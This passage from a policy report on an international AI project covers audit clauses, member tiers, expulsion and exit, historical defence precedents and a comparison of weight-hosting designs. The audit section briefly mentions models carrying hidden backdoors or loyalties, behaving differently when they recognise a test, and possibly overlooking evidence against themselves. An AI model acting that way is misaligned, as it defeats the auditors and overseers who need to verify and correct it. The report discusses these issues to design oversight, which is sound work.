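Some of OpenAI's terms would still suit a joint project. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see the evidence, and it can complain to that committee directly. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and equipment. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who should fund evaluators in the long run. A joint project could pay for audits from its common budget at a fixed rate, so that the custodian couldn't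 punish a critical auditor with a smaller contract.

### What no audit can yet show

No audit can yet prove that a model has no backdoor or hidden loyalty. An auditor who finds nothing may have looked for the wrong trigger or the wrong internal signal, and *AI Integrity* describes its methods for detecting tampering as significantly underdeveloped.

An audit also cannot guarantee how a model will behave in new situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, and that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so tests can help members compare two versions even if they can't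 certify either.

Groups of AI agents are even harder to audit. After helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt admitted that researchers lack good methods for understanding many agents working together. There was too much material for people to read, so his team had to leave much of it to AI agents. The team judged those agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Auditors of a joint project would face the same volume of material. They should at least use another developer's model to read it, since a model with a hidden loyalty might overlook evidence against itself.

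### A model audit clause

A treaty clause could read as follows:

1. The custodian gives members 14 days' notice of each new version, with its fingerprint and a list of changes to the weights, standing instructions and safeguards.
2. One joint audit covers each version and starts within ten working days of the notice. Any three members can call another. Any single member can demand a rerun of its own answers, which the custodian must allow within 48 hours.
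3. On the custodian's machines, auditors can query every version, including those without safeguards, see output probabilities, study the internals and fine-tune test copies. They can also read training records, usage records and internal messages about safety, and interview any employee in private. They take no weights away.
4. Auditors report within 60 days. The custodian has seven working days to request redactions, and the project's appeal panel decides on them within ten.
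5. Cleared staff from every member receive the findings, without restricted training methods. The panel sees everything. The report lists each request the custodian refused and explains how refusals and redactions affected the conclusions.
6. If the custodian or its host government refuses access or misses a deadline, the auditors tell all members within 24 hours. Unless access resumes within 14 days, the new version leaves service, the last audited version stays available, and members can withhold payments.

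The deadlines are a compromise between auditing and speed. If every version waited for a 60-day audit, the project would lose half of a four-month lead over open models. Routine versions could therefore enter service after the 14 days' notice, while the audit continues. A version with dangerous new abilities should wait for the audit result.

The members should nominate the auditors. The custodian could object to a nominee on security grounds, but the panel would decide. Otherwise the custodian could keep out anyone who asked difficult questions. Auditors who see restricted methods should accept the same nine-month paid period away from competing laboratories as exchange staff. OpenAI's protocols also include a cooling-off period for assessors.

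The penalty for a refusal leaves the old version running because cutting off the service would hurt the members more than the custodian. Withholding payments would worry a company, but a host government that supplied half the money could ignore it. A refusal would still serve as a warning to the other members, and each ministry should have a list ready of the work it would move to another model the day it heard of it.

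## Moving members between tiers and handling withdrawal

Members, like the custodian, can break the rules, and some governments will want to leave. The treaty therefore needs procedures for admitting members, raising or lowering their access, and ending it. These procedures have limits, because the project can take back some kinds of access but not others.

### What the project can take back

The custodian can close a remote account within minutes, though the member keeps every answer it has saved. The custodian can shut down a sealed copy by refusing to renew its permission to run. Until that permission expires, the decryption key stays in the chips' memory, and a government that expects to lose the model has its strongest reason to attack the chips.

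Cancelling a key share takes more work. The remaining members have to unlock the stored weights, encrypt them with a new key, split that key among themselves and delete the old files. The departed member's share then no longer works. Suppose one of MacAskill's nine founders leaves. Two thirds of eight rounds up to six, so the threshold stays at six, but three founders could block a decision, down from four. If each has a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that the group can't unlock the weights rises from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 170. A threshold of five would cut it to about 1 in 2,700. The treaty should set a threshold for each possible number of founders, so that nobody has to negotiate one during a dispute.

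The project can't take back a full copy of the model weights or a training method that a member's engineers have learned. Members should therefore receive the access that is easiest to revoke first and access that can't be revoked last.

| Access | Earliest date | How the project ends it | What the member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | On joining | Closes the account | Saved answers |
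| Key share | On joining | Makes a new key | Nothing usable |
| Sealed copy | After 12 months and a security inspection | Lets the permission expire and removes the servers | Nothing, unless it broke the seal |
| Restricted research findings and staff places | After 24 months, for vetted people | Stops sending new findings | Everything its staff have learned |
| Full copy | Only by unanimous vote, and probably never | Can't | The model |

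Members will dislike waiting to move up a tier, because they have less bargaining power after they hand over their money and chips. The treaty should set the timetable at the start and require that members move up automatically when they pass each test.

### Britain and the F-35's source code

After it had begun paying for the F-35, Britain bargained for access to the jet's source code, the readable text of its software, so that it could change the software without American help. On 14 March 2006 its defence procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told the US Congress that Britain needed "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft. British and Australian officials said they wouldn't sign the next agreement without the technology to operate and sustain their jets, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

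The programme had no settled rule that Britain could appeal to. That month, GAO found that American officials were dealing with such questions as they arose. By the end of March Britain had spent £560 million, and a parliamentary committee later urged the government to develop a "Plan B" aircraft if assurances didn't come by the end of the year, as FlightGlobal reported.

That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair promised in a statement that Britain could "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the jet, but officials were still working out the details, according to FlightGlobal. Drayson signed on 12 December and told reporters it was still right to have a Plan B, DefenceTalk reported. Three years later the Pentagon refused to give any partner the source code.

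Britain kept its place in the programme, its contracts and the right to buy the jets. It also got a laboratory in Florida, shared with Australia, where British staff prepare the data files the jet uses to recognise threats. The programme lost little beyond months of argument and kept its largest foreign contributor. The 2006 statement promised Britain certain abilities but did not mention the code, so Washington could withhold the code and still claim to have kept its word. An AI treaty should list the files, model versions and delivery dates that each tier includes.

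### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

Turkey became a development partner in the F-35 programme in 2002, committed $175 million and planned to buy 100 jets. In 2017 it agreed to buy Russian S-400 air defence systems for an estimated $2.5 billion. The Pentagon feared that operating them near the F-35 would help Russia learn how to detect the jet, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

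In June 2019 the Pentagon gave Turkey until 31 July to cancel its purchase of the S-400 air defence system or lose F-35 training for its staff in the United States. "None of the steps we are taking are irreversible," said Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2019). The first S-400 shipment reached Turkey on 12 July, and five days later the Trump administration announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme.

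Lord said that the other partners agreed to Turkey's removal from the F-35 program, according to AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019), but Washington made the decision. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the removal unilateral and complained that nobody had answered its proposal for a working group with NATO.

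The F-35 partners' 2006 agreement let a country withdraw if it paid its fair share of the costs, but seems to have offered no easy way to expel a member. In April 2021 the other eight partners replaced it with one that left Turkey out, according to The National's *US notifies Turkey of its exclusion from new F-35 consortium agreement*.

Turkish companies made more than 900 of the F-35's parts, and the Pentagon estimated that they would lose over $9 billion in future work. The United States expected to spend $500 million to $600 million to move that work elsewhere by March 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*. The move took longer than planned. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, says the Turkish contracts had largely ended by 2022. A joint AI project would have similar difficulty expelling a member that supplied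 its chips.

Turkey kept its manufacturing experience but none of the jets. Lockheed Martin had formally handed over the first one in June 2018, but it stayed in the United States for pilot training. The United States could reverse Turkey's access mainly because the pilots trained on American soil. If Turkey had already flown its jets home, Washington could have withheld parts and updates but couldn't have stopped Turkey from operating them beside the Russian radars.

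Turkey may return as a buyer. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and would get F-35s, but the State Department told Newdick that Turkey's eligibility hadn't changed. Under a 2019 law, two cabinet secretaries must certify that Turkey no longer has the systems and has given credible assurances that it won't acquire them again. Congress must then have 90 days before any transfer. These conditions give Turkey a clear path back, although Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *18 Members of Congress speak out against Turkey’s reinstatement* (2026) shows that some lawmakers want to block its return. Even if the jets arrive, Turkish companies would need a separate agreement to get their work back.

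### Britain and Galileo's encrypted service

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its open signal, but only governments and users they approve, such as armed forces and police, may use its encrypted service, which is harder to jam. In 2011, when Britain was still a member, the EU adopted rules that let a non-member use the service only after signing agreements on security and access. Such an agreement might let the country's companies build receivers, but not the security modules inside them.

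Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016. In January 2018 the European Commission decided to move Galileo's backup security centre from England to Spain and warned that British companies would lose access to secret work. Britain asked to delay the next round of satellite contracts, but the other countries in the European Space Agency went ahead that June. On 30 November Theresa May's government said British forces would not rely on a system whose security Britain couldn't help design.

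British engineers kept what they had learned from building the navigation payloads for 34 Galileo satellites, and the public kept access to the open signal. The government got no refund of the roughly £1.2 billion it had contributed. It set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, which would probably have cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020. The EU lost a large contributor and some experienced suppliers. The British government had predicted that this would cost the EU up to €1 billion and delay the project by up to three years, but it had an incentive to estimate high.

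The rules covered this situation, but the two sides still quarrelled because the rules allowed an access agreement with a non-member and did not guarantee one. A joint AI project should attach the terms for former members to the treaty, so that a government knows before it joins what access it would have after leaving.

### New Zealand and nuclear ships

New Zealand's Labour government came to power in 1984 on a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. In February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration cancelled joint exercises and stopped sharing much of its intelligence with New Zealand. In August 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty that also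 includes Australia.

ANZUS has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and it doesn't mention port visits. New Zealand kept its alliance with Australia and its place in the Five Eyes interception network, but it received less American material. Its armed forces were hurt most, because they lost regular training with their strongest partner. The United States lost the use of New Zealand's ports, and Australia had to hold separate exercises with each ally.

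New Zealand kept the policy despite the pressure, and its parliament made it law in 1987. The two governments restored ties slowly, and no American warship visited again until 2016. The partnership survived partly because the United States suspended some forms of cooperation and left others alone. A joint project could likewise lower a member's tier for one kind of access and leave the rest in place.

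### Fear of expulsion and careless security

A member that fears expulsion will prepare for it. Newdick reports that Turkey is developing its own stealth fighter, Kaan, and has signed for 20 Eurofighters. *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Canada and some European buyers were reconsidering the F-35 in March 2025, and cites a warning that delayed American updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. Lockheed Martin replied that it supplies all the infrastructure and data its customers need. The European alternatives lack the F-35's stealth, so buyers who chose them for independence would get a weaker aircraft. In an AI project, a member that feared expulsion could staff a backup laboratory with engineers who had learned the project's methods, which would add to proliferation risk.

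A member that can't be expelled has the opposite problem. Suppose better security would cost it €100 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. If a leak costs the project €5 billion, shared equally among nine members, the improvement saves the project €200 million a year on average but this member only €22 million, so a government that counted only its own costs wouldn't pay for it.

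A penalty could make up the missing €78 million a year. If the project punished only leaks, the penalty would have to be worth nearly €2 billion, because better security prevents a leak in only four years out of a hundred. A threat that large might persuade members to build their own model. If inspectors checked every year and always noticed poor security, a penalty worth just over €78 million would be enough, and if they noticed it half the time, the penalty would have to be worth €156 million. These figures are illustrative, but the project should clearly prefer frequent inspections with modest penalties, and reserve expulsion for deliberate betrayal.

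### Admission and probation

Before joining, a government should have laws that punish leaks, a system for vetting staff, and a named agency responsible for its accounts. It should also promise to notify the project before it signs any later contract for equipment that could expose secrets to a rival. According to Bianet, Turkey publicly confirmed its talks with Russia about a year before it finalised the S-400 purchase, so such a rule would have given its partners time to object.

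A Lockheed Martin executive told a Canadian House of Commons committee that Canada entered the lowest tier of the F-35 programme by paying about $150 million over ten years. A joint AI project could also sell extra capacity, but payment shouldn't earn a member restricted findings or a sealed copy. Otherwise a rich government with poor security could buy the access that is hardest to take back.

New members would spend 12 months on probation, with remote access, a key share and access to low-risk safety findings. The inspectors would check whether these members reported lost documents and closed unused accounts. A founder could object to a promotion in writing, and the project's appeal panel would decide.

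### Suspension and expulsion

Each founder would have one vote on suspension, however much it had invested, and the accused member would have none. If votes were allocated by investment, as in MacAskill's plan, the United States could suspend any member without another founder's support. The table assumes nine founders.

| What happened | What follows at once | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
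| A member fails a security inspection | It drops one tier until it passes | The inspectors, with a right of appeal |
| It misses a payment | It loses reserved capacity after 60 days | The rule applies automatically |
| It reports a leak within 24 hours | A joint investigation, without a penalty for reporting | The appeal panel |
| It hides a leak or passes access to an outsider | The custodian suspends the access involved for up to seven days | Six of the other eight founders |
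| It buys equipment that could expose secrets to a rival | It gets a written warning and 90 days to change course | Six of the other eight founders |
| It quarrels with another member about something else | Nothing | This isn't a ground for suspension |

If the project treated reported and hidden leaks alike, members would learn to hide them. The rule in the last row would protect a government like New Zealand's, whose policy on ships didn't endanger anyone's secrets. Expelling a member would take the same six votes, after a hearing and 30 days' notice. These votes would also have to bind the host's export authorities, or the host could still cut off allied users on its own, as Washington did in June 2026.

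The host is the hardest member to punish because the computers would still be on its soil even if six governments voted to expel it. Those governments could withhold their payments and their key shares for new versions, and continue with the model at a site in another country. Without a second site, expulsion would have little effect.

### Refunds and duties after exit

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a Canadian official described what leaving the F-35 partnership would involve. A country that left but still wanted the jet would buy it through the American government and pay extra fees. A country that no longer wanted it would have to compensate its partners, who had planned around its contribution ($550 million in Canada's case). Its companies' existing contracts would run out, and openparliament.ca quotes a warning that no new ones would follow. An AI project could likewise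 let a former member buy remote access at full price, as an ordinary customer.

The treaty should set out in advance how to refund a member that leaves. In July 2019 American officials were still discussing whether to reimburse Turkey for the jets it had bought, which the US Air Force later began to take over. Iran and France argued over the Eurodif loan until 1991. A simple rule would refund payments for unused service in full and return a share of the money spent on equipment, based on its remaining life. If a member paid €1 billion towards data centres that last five years and left after two, the project would owe it €600 million. The project could deduct the proven cost of a breach, such as replacing a supplier, but couldn't add a fine.

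Paying the refund in three yearly instalments would give the former member a reason to keep its promises. Its secrecy duties would outlast membership, as under the Cardiff treaty. It would return its sealed servers for destruction, keep staff who knew restricted methods away from competing teams for nine months, and delete its saved answers, although nobody could confirm the deletion. In return, it would keep remote access for 180 days so that its ministries could move their work elsewhere. Deliveries of restricted findings would stop on the day it gave notice, and its sealed copies would switch to seven-day permissions.

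Some governments would give up €600 million to exploit a valuable method sooner. The project protects itself against this mainly by sharing few such methods with members it has known for less than two years.

A member that wanted to return would start again with remote access and a new probation. If it had been expelled, the expulsion decision would have to state what the member must change before reapplying, as the American law does for Turkey, so that readmission didn't depend on who was then in office.

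## Choosing a design: a worked comparison

How often a project needs its rules on suspension and exit depends partly on where it keeps the model weights. Published comparisons mostly address an earlier choice, whether to have a joint project at all. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties, and puts the allied project first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. Abecassis and colleagues compare a partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies. Only the partnership gets the top mark on all three of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, though importing closed models and adopting open ones match it on cost. Both comparisons rest on their authors' judgement, and each favours the kind of project its authors propose.

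The location of the weights gets less attention. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to choose between licensing the model, running it centrally and publishing it. Belfield compares central remote access, which he considers more secure, with sending the weights to licensed bodies in each country, which could adapt the model and answer faster. Under the second option, inspectors would have to monitor those bodies for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, much as the IAEA monitors reactor fuel. Belfield gives no figures for either option.

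### An imaginary project

Suppose a project has nine members. The leading state has half the computing power, and two states with strong laboratories have a quarter each. The other six mainly pay or supply parts, and have enough servers to run the model for their ministries but not to train one. The project could choose among four designs:

- Full copies: all nine members hold readable weights.
- Remote access: a custodian in the leading state holds the weights and serves the other eight, which have no audit rights.
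- Sealed copies: the custodian trains and runs the model at its own site, and the other eight run sealed copies. Any six of the nine key shares unlock them.
- Mixed plan: the leading state and the two laboratory states hold the weights, the other six have remote access through any of the three, and all nine have audit rights.

Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* also suggests tiers of membership, as a way to admit more countries while protecting sensitive technology.

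| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over open-weight models | 17 weeks (four months) | Average measured in early 2026 |
| Yearly chance of a leak from a readable copy | 5% per holder | Invented |
| Yearly chance of a leak from a sealed copy | 1% per site | Invented |
| Time for which a leak wipes out the lead | Half a year | Invented |
| Approval by six of nine members | 6 weeks | Invented |
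| Installing a new sealed copy | 1 week | Invented |
| Host government's preview under remote access | 2 weeks | Invented |
| Notice and audit under the mixed plan | 2 weeks, or 60 days for one version in four | Proposed audit clause; the one in four is invented |
| Cut-off by the leading state | 13 weeks, in one year out of ten | Invented |
| Share of all use by the other eight members | 60% | Invented |

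The preview resembles one planned in an American executive order of June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US government would get a voluntary preview before any trusted partner gets access.

### Leaks, delays and cut-offs

The formula for several holders gives these yearly leak risks:

- Full copies: 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%
- Remote access: 5%
- Sealed copies: 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁸ = 12%
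- Mixed plan: 1 − 0.95³ = 14%, or 10% with only two holders

The figure for sealed copies may be too low. *AI Security Priorities* describes today's protected chips as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings, and a host government might itself try to steal a copy.

If the leading state cuts off the others, a member with a full copy keeps the model but gets no new versions. Its copy arrived six weeks late, so it starts the cut-off 11 weeks ahead of the open models, which catch up 11 weeks later. Over a 13-week cut-off, the member's lead averages about 40% of its usual size. A sealed copy loses its lead in the same way, as long as six of the other eight members keep supplying their key shares.

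Members with only remote access lose the model at once and have to fall back on an open one. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test that shows how much weaker the fallback can be. Models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

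A ministry could still use the open model to sort security logs or review code, since these tasks don't require the best model available. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computers for running open or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise governments to keep their own copies of open weights, because in July Washington was reportedly considering restricting Chinese open models.

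Under the mixed plan, the two laboratory states would still have the weights and half the computers. The other eight members normally account for 60% of use, so they could get 50/60, or 83%, of their usual service. This works only if the laboratory states can legally ignore the leading state's order and choose to do so.

| | Full copies | Remote access | Sealed copies | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
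| Yearly leak risk | 37% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| Time added to a release | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 3.6 weeks on average |
| Share of the lead used up | 35% | 12% | 41% | 21% |
| Loss in a 13-week cut-off | About 60% of the lead | All of the lead | About 60% of the lead | About a sixth of the service |
| What a member can verify | The whole model, but not how others use it | Only the answers, which members can compare | Which software and weights its own copy runs, but not the internals | Internals, sample answers and usage records, through joint auditors |

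The mixed plan's 3.6-week wait is an average. Three in four versions wait 2 weeks and one in four waits 60 days, or 8.6 weeks, which gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8.6.

### What an approval round costs

A six-week approval round uses about a third of a 17-week lead. Under MacAskill's plan, deployment is a major decision, so every release would need the consent of two thirds of the founders. Approval could take longer than six weeks, since the Pentagon's reviews of technology exports usually took a year. A 12-week round would use 71% of the lead.

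The voting rule affects the delay as much as the deadline does. Suppose each of nine governments independently has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of answering within six weeks. The chance that all nine answer in time is 0.9⁹, or 39%, while the chance that at least six do is 99%. Unanimity rules are still common. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes a body that gives the EU 45% of the votes and any other member about 10%, yet requires unanimity on many issues.

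The effect of a vote also depends on whether members are approving releases or training runs. If training continues while they vote on a release, users get each version six weeks late, but the project keeps its technical lead. If the next training run has to wait for the vote, three rounds delay the project by 18 weeks, which is more than its whole lead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board with the power to approve or reject new training runs in a purely American project. A joint project that copied this could ask for approval several weeks before the previous run ended, when early test results were available.

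Warnings can travel much faster than decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

### Ranking the designs

To rank the designs, it helps to express leaks, delays and cut-offs in one unit. A reasonable choice is the average lead over open models that a member without a laboratory has in its own hands over a year:

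lead in use = (17 − delay) × (1 − half the yearly leak risk) × (1 − share lost to cut-offs).

The calculation halves the leak risk because a leak wipes out the lead for half a year. For remote access, a 13-week cut-off one year in ten removes 2.5% of the lead, so the result is 15 × 0.975 × 0.975 = 14.3 weeks. The mixed plan gives 13.4 × 0.929 × 0.996 = 12.4 weeks. Sealed copies give 10 × 0.938 × 0.985 = 9.2 weeks, and full copies give 11 × 0.815 × 0.985 = 8.8 weeks. Because so many of the inputs are invented, a difference of less than a week means little.

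Remote access ranks first, but the measure ignores verification, and remote access without audit rights lets members verify the least. Giving members the same audit rights as under the mixed plan would raise the delay to 3.6 weeks and lower the result to 12.7. Most of the gap between the two designs therefore comes from the audits, while the two extra holders add only about 0.3 weeks of delay.

### Changing one assumption at a time

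| Change | Full copies | Remote access | Sealed copies | Mixed plan | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 14.3 | 9.2 | 12.4 | |
| One paying member is four times as likely to leak | 8.3 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 12.4 | None |
| A new attack makes sealed copies as easy to steal as readable ones | 8.8 | 14.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 | Full copies pass sealed copies |
| The leading state cuts the others off for 13 weeks every year | 7.6 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 11.9 | The mixed plan passes remote access |
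| The lead is 6 weeks | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.2 | Full and sealed copies become pointless |
| The lead is 6 weeks and the project drops approval rounds | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 | Full copies come first and the mixed plan last |
| The lead is two years | 80 | 97 | 91 | 93 | None, but sealed copies almost reach the mixed plan |

A weak holder doesn't change the ranking, even if it is one of the laboratory states. In that case the mixed plan's leak risk would rise to 28% and its result would fall to 11.5 weeks, but it would still rank second. However, the measure counts a leak only as lost lead. If the stolen weights could help someone make a biological weapon, a 37% yearly leak risk would rule out full copies whatever their score.

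An unreliable leading state changes the ranking of the designs. The mixed plan beats remote access once cut-offs average more than about nine weeks a year, or about three weeks if both designs include audits.

Gaps in access during 2026 fell on both sides of these thresholds. Ordinary users lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited 156 days between the announcement of the first Mythos model and confirmation that it had access to one. The agency had no treaty and had paid for nothing, so a member of a joint project could expect better access. But even close allies can lose access. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test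 latest AI models, minister says* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

With a six-week lead, an approval round takes as long as the lead itself. A leak would also give away little, so the members could reasonably drop the round and share full copies. Sharing full copies then ranks first, but only because the host still takes two weeks for its preview. If the host also gave up the preview, remote access would rank first again, by 5.7 weeks to 4.8.

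### What a small supplier state would want

A state that supplies chipmaking parts but has no laboratory needs a right to the next version more than a copy of any one version. It might ask for a full copy because nobody can take it back, but with a four-month lead, open models would match that copy within 11 weeks. The mixed plan serves the supplier better because the supplier could turn to a laboratory state if the leading state refused service. If it trusted none of the three holders, it would prefer a sealed copy and a key share.

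A supplier country's bargaining power comes from the chipmaking components it provides. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could gain access to a leading country's weights by credibly threatening to withhold essential components. Belfield is more cautious, because the East Asian suppliers depend on the United States for their defence against China. A supplier can keep its bargaining power for longer by delivering in stages, with each shipment due only after it has received the latest version of the model.

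Suppliers without such rare products have to bargain with more ordinary ones. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* recommends that Australia invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised datasets, and use its standing as an ally to shape its access to American models. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that governments which assume they will be able to get AI from somewhere could be left scrambling for access at the last moment.

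### What the leading state would want

The leading state would prefer remote access only, because its own order to cut off access wouldn't apply to itself and it would avoid both the approval rounds and the audits. On the assumptions above, it would have 14.6 weeks of lead in use, against 12.4 under the mixed plan. For the mixed plan to match that, the partners' money, chips and researchers would have to lengthen the project's lead by about two and a half weeks. The partners could treat that figure as a target, although it depends on invented inputs.

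Besides its computers, the leading state has most of the research secrets and can threaten to proceed alone. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the decisions itself and merely notify or consult its allies, since it wouldn't want to be outvoted. The allies could still leave, and he describes a joint project without the United States as second-best but credible enough to give them some leverage. In the imaginary project, the two laboratory states have the best chance of making a threat to leave work, because together they have as much computing power as the leading state.

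A leading state that pushes too hard may create its own competitors. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while the gap in ability is large and allies find the terms credible. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with GPS. The United States could deny others the signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski add that revenue from foreign customers gives American AI companies a reason to keep serving them, but that the order of June 2026 overrode this incentive.

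### What a non-member would want

A government outside the project that only wants to use the model would benefit from the mixed plan, because it could buy remote access from three holders instead of one if the treaty let each of them sell it. To qualify for the benefits in MacAskill's plan, it would have to promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, a limit the project could change later. The value of that promise depends on whether the government could otherwise train such a model, so a country with many chips can ask for much more in return than a country with none.

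A non-member can also offer political alignment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt data centre campus.

A rival state might welcome full copies, which would give its spies nine places to attack. If it feared a surprise attack more than it wanted to steal, it would have reason to prefer a design that gives several governments real control. Belfield argues that a leader would find it hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to join such an attack. A joint project also has to tell its members when a large training run will start and how much computing it will use, and it could share some of that information with a rival without giving up its advantage.

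Forethought points out that threats from non-members work less well once the project includes the whole chip supply chain, because non-members can no longer withhold an essential component or persuade a supplier to withhold one. A government that expects to stay outside should therefore negotiate its terms before the supplier states join.
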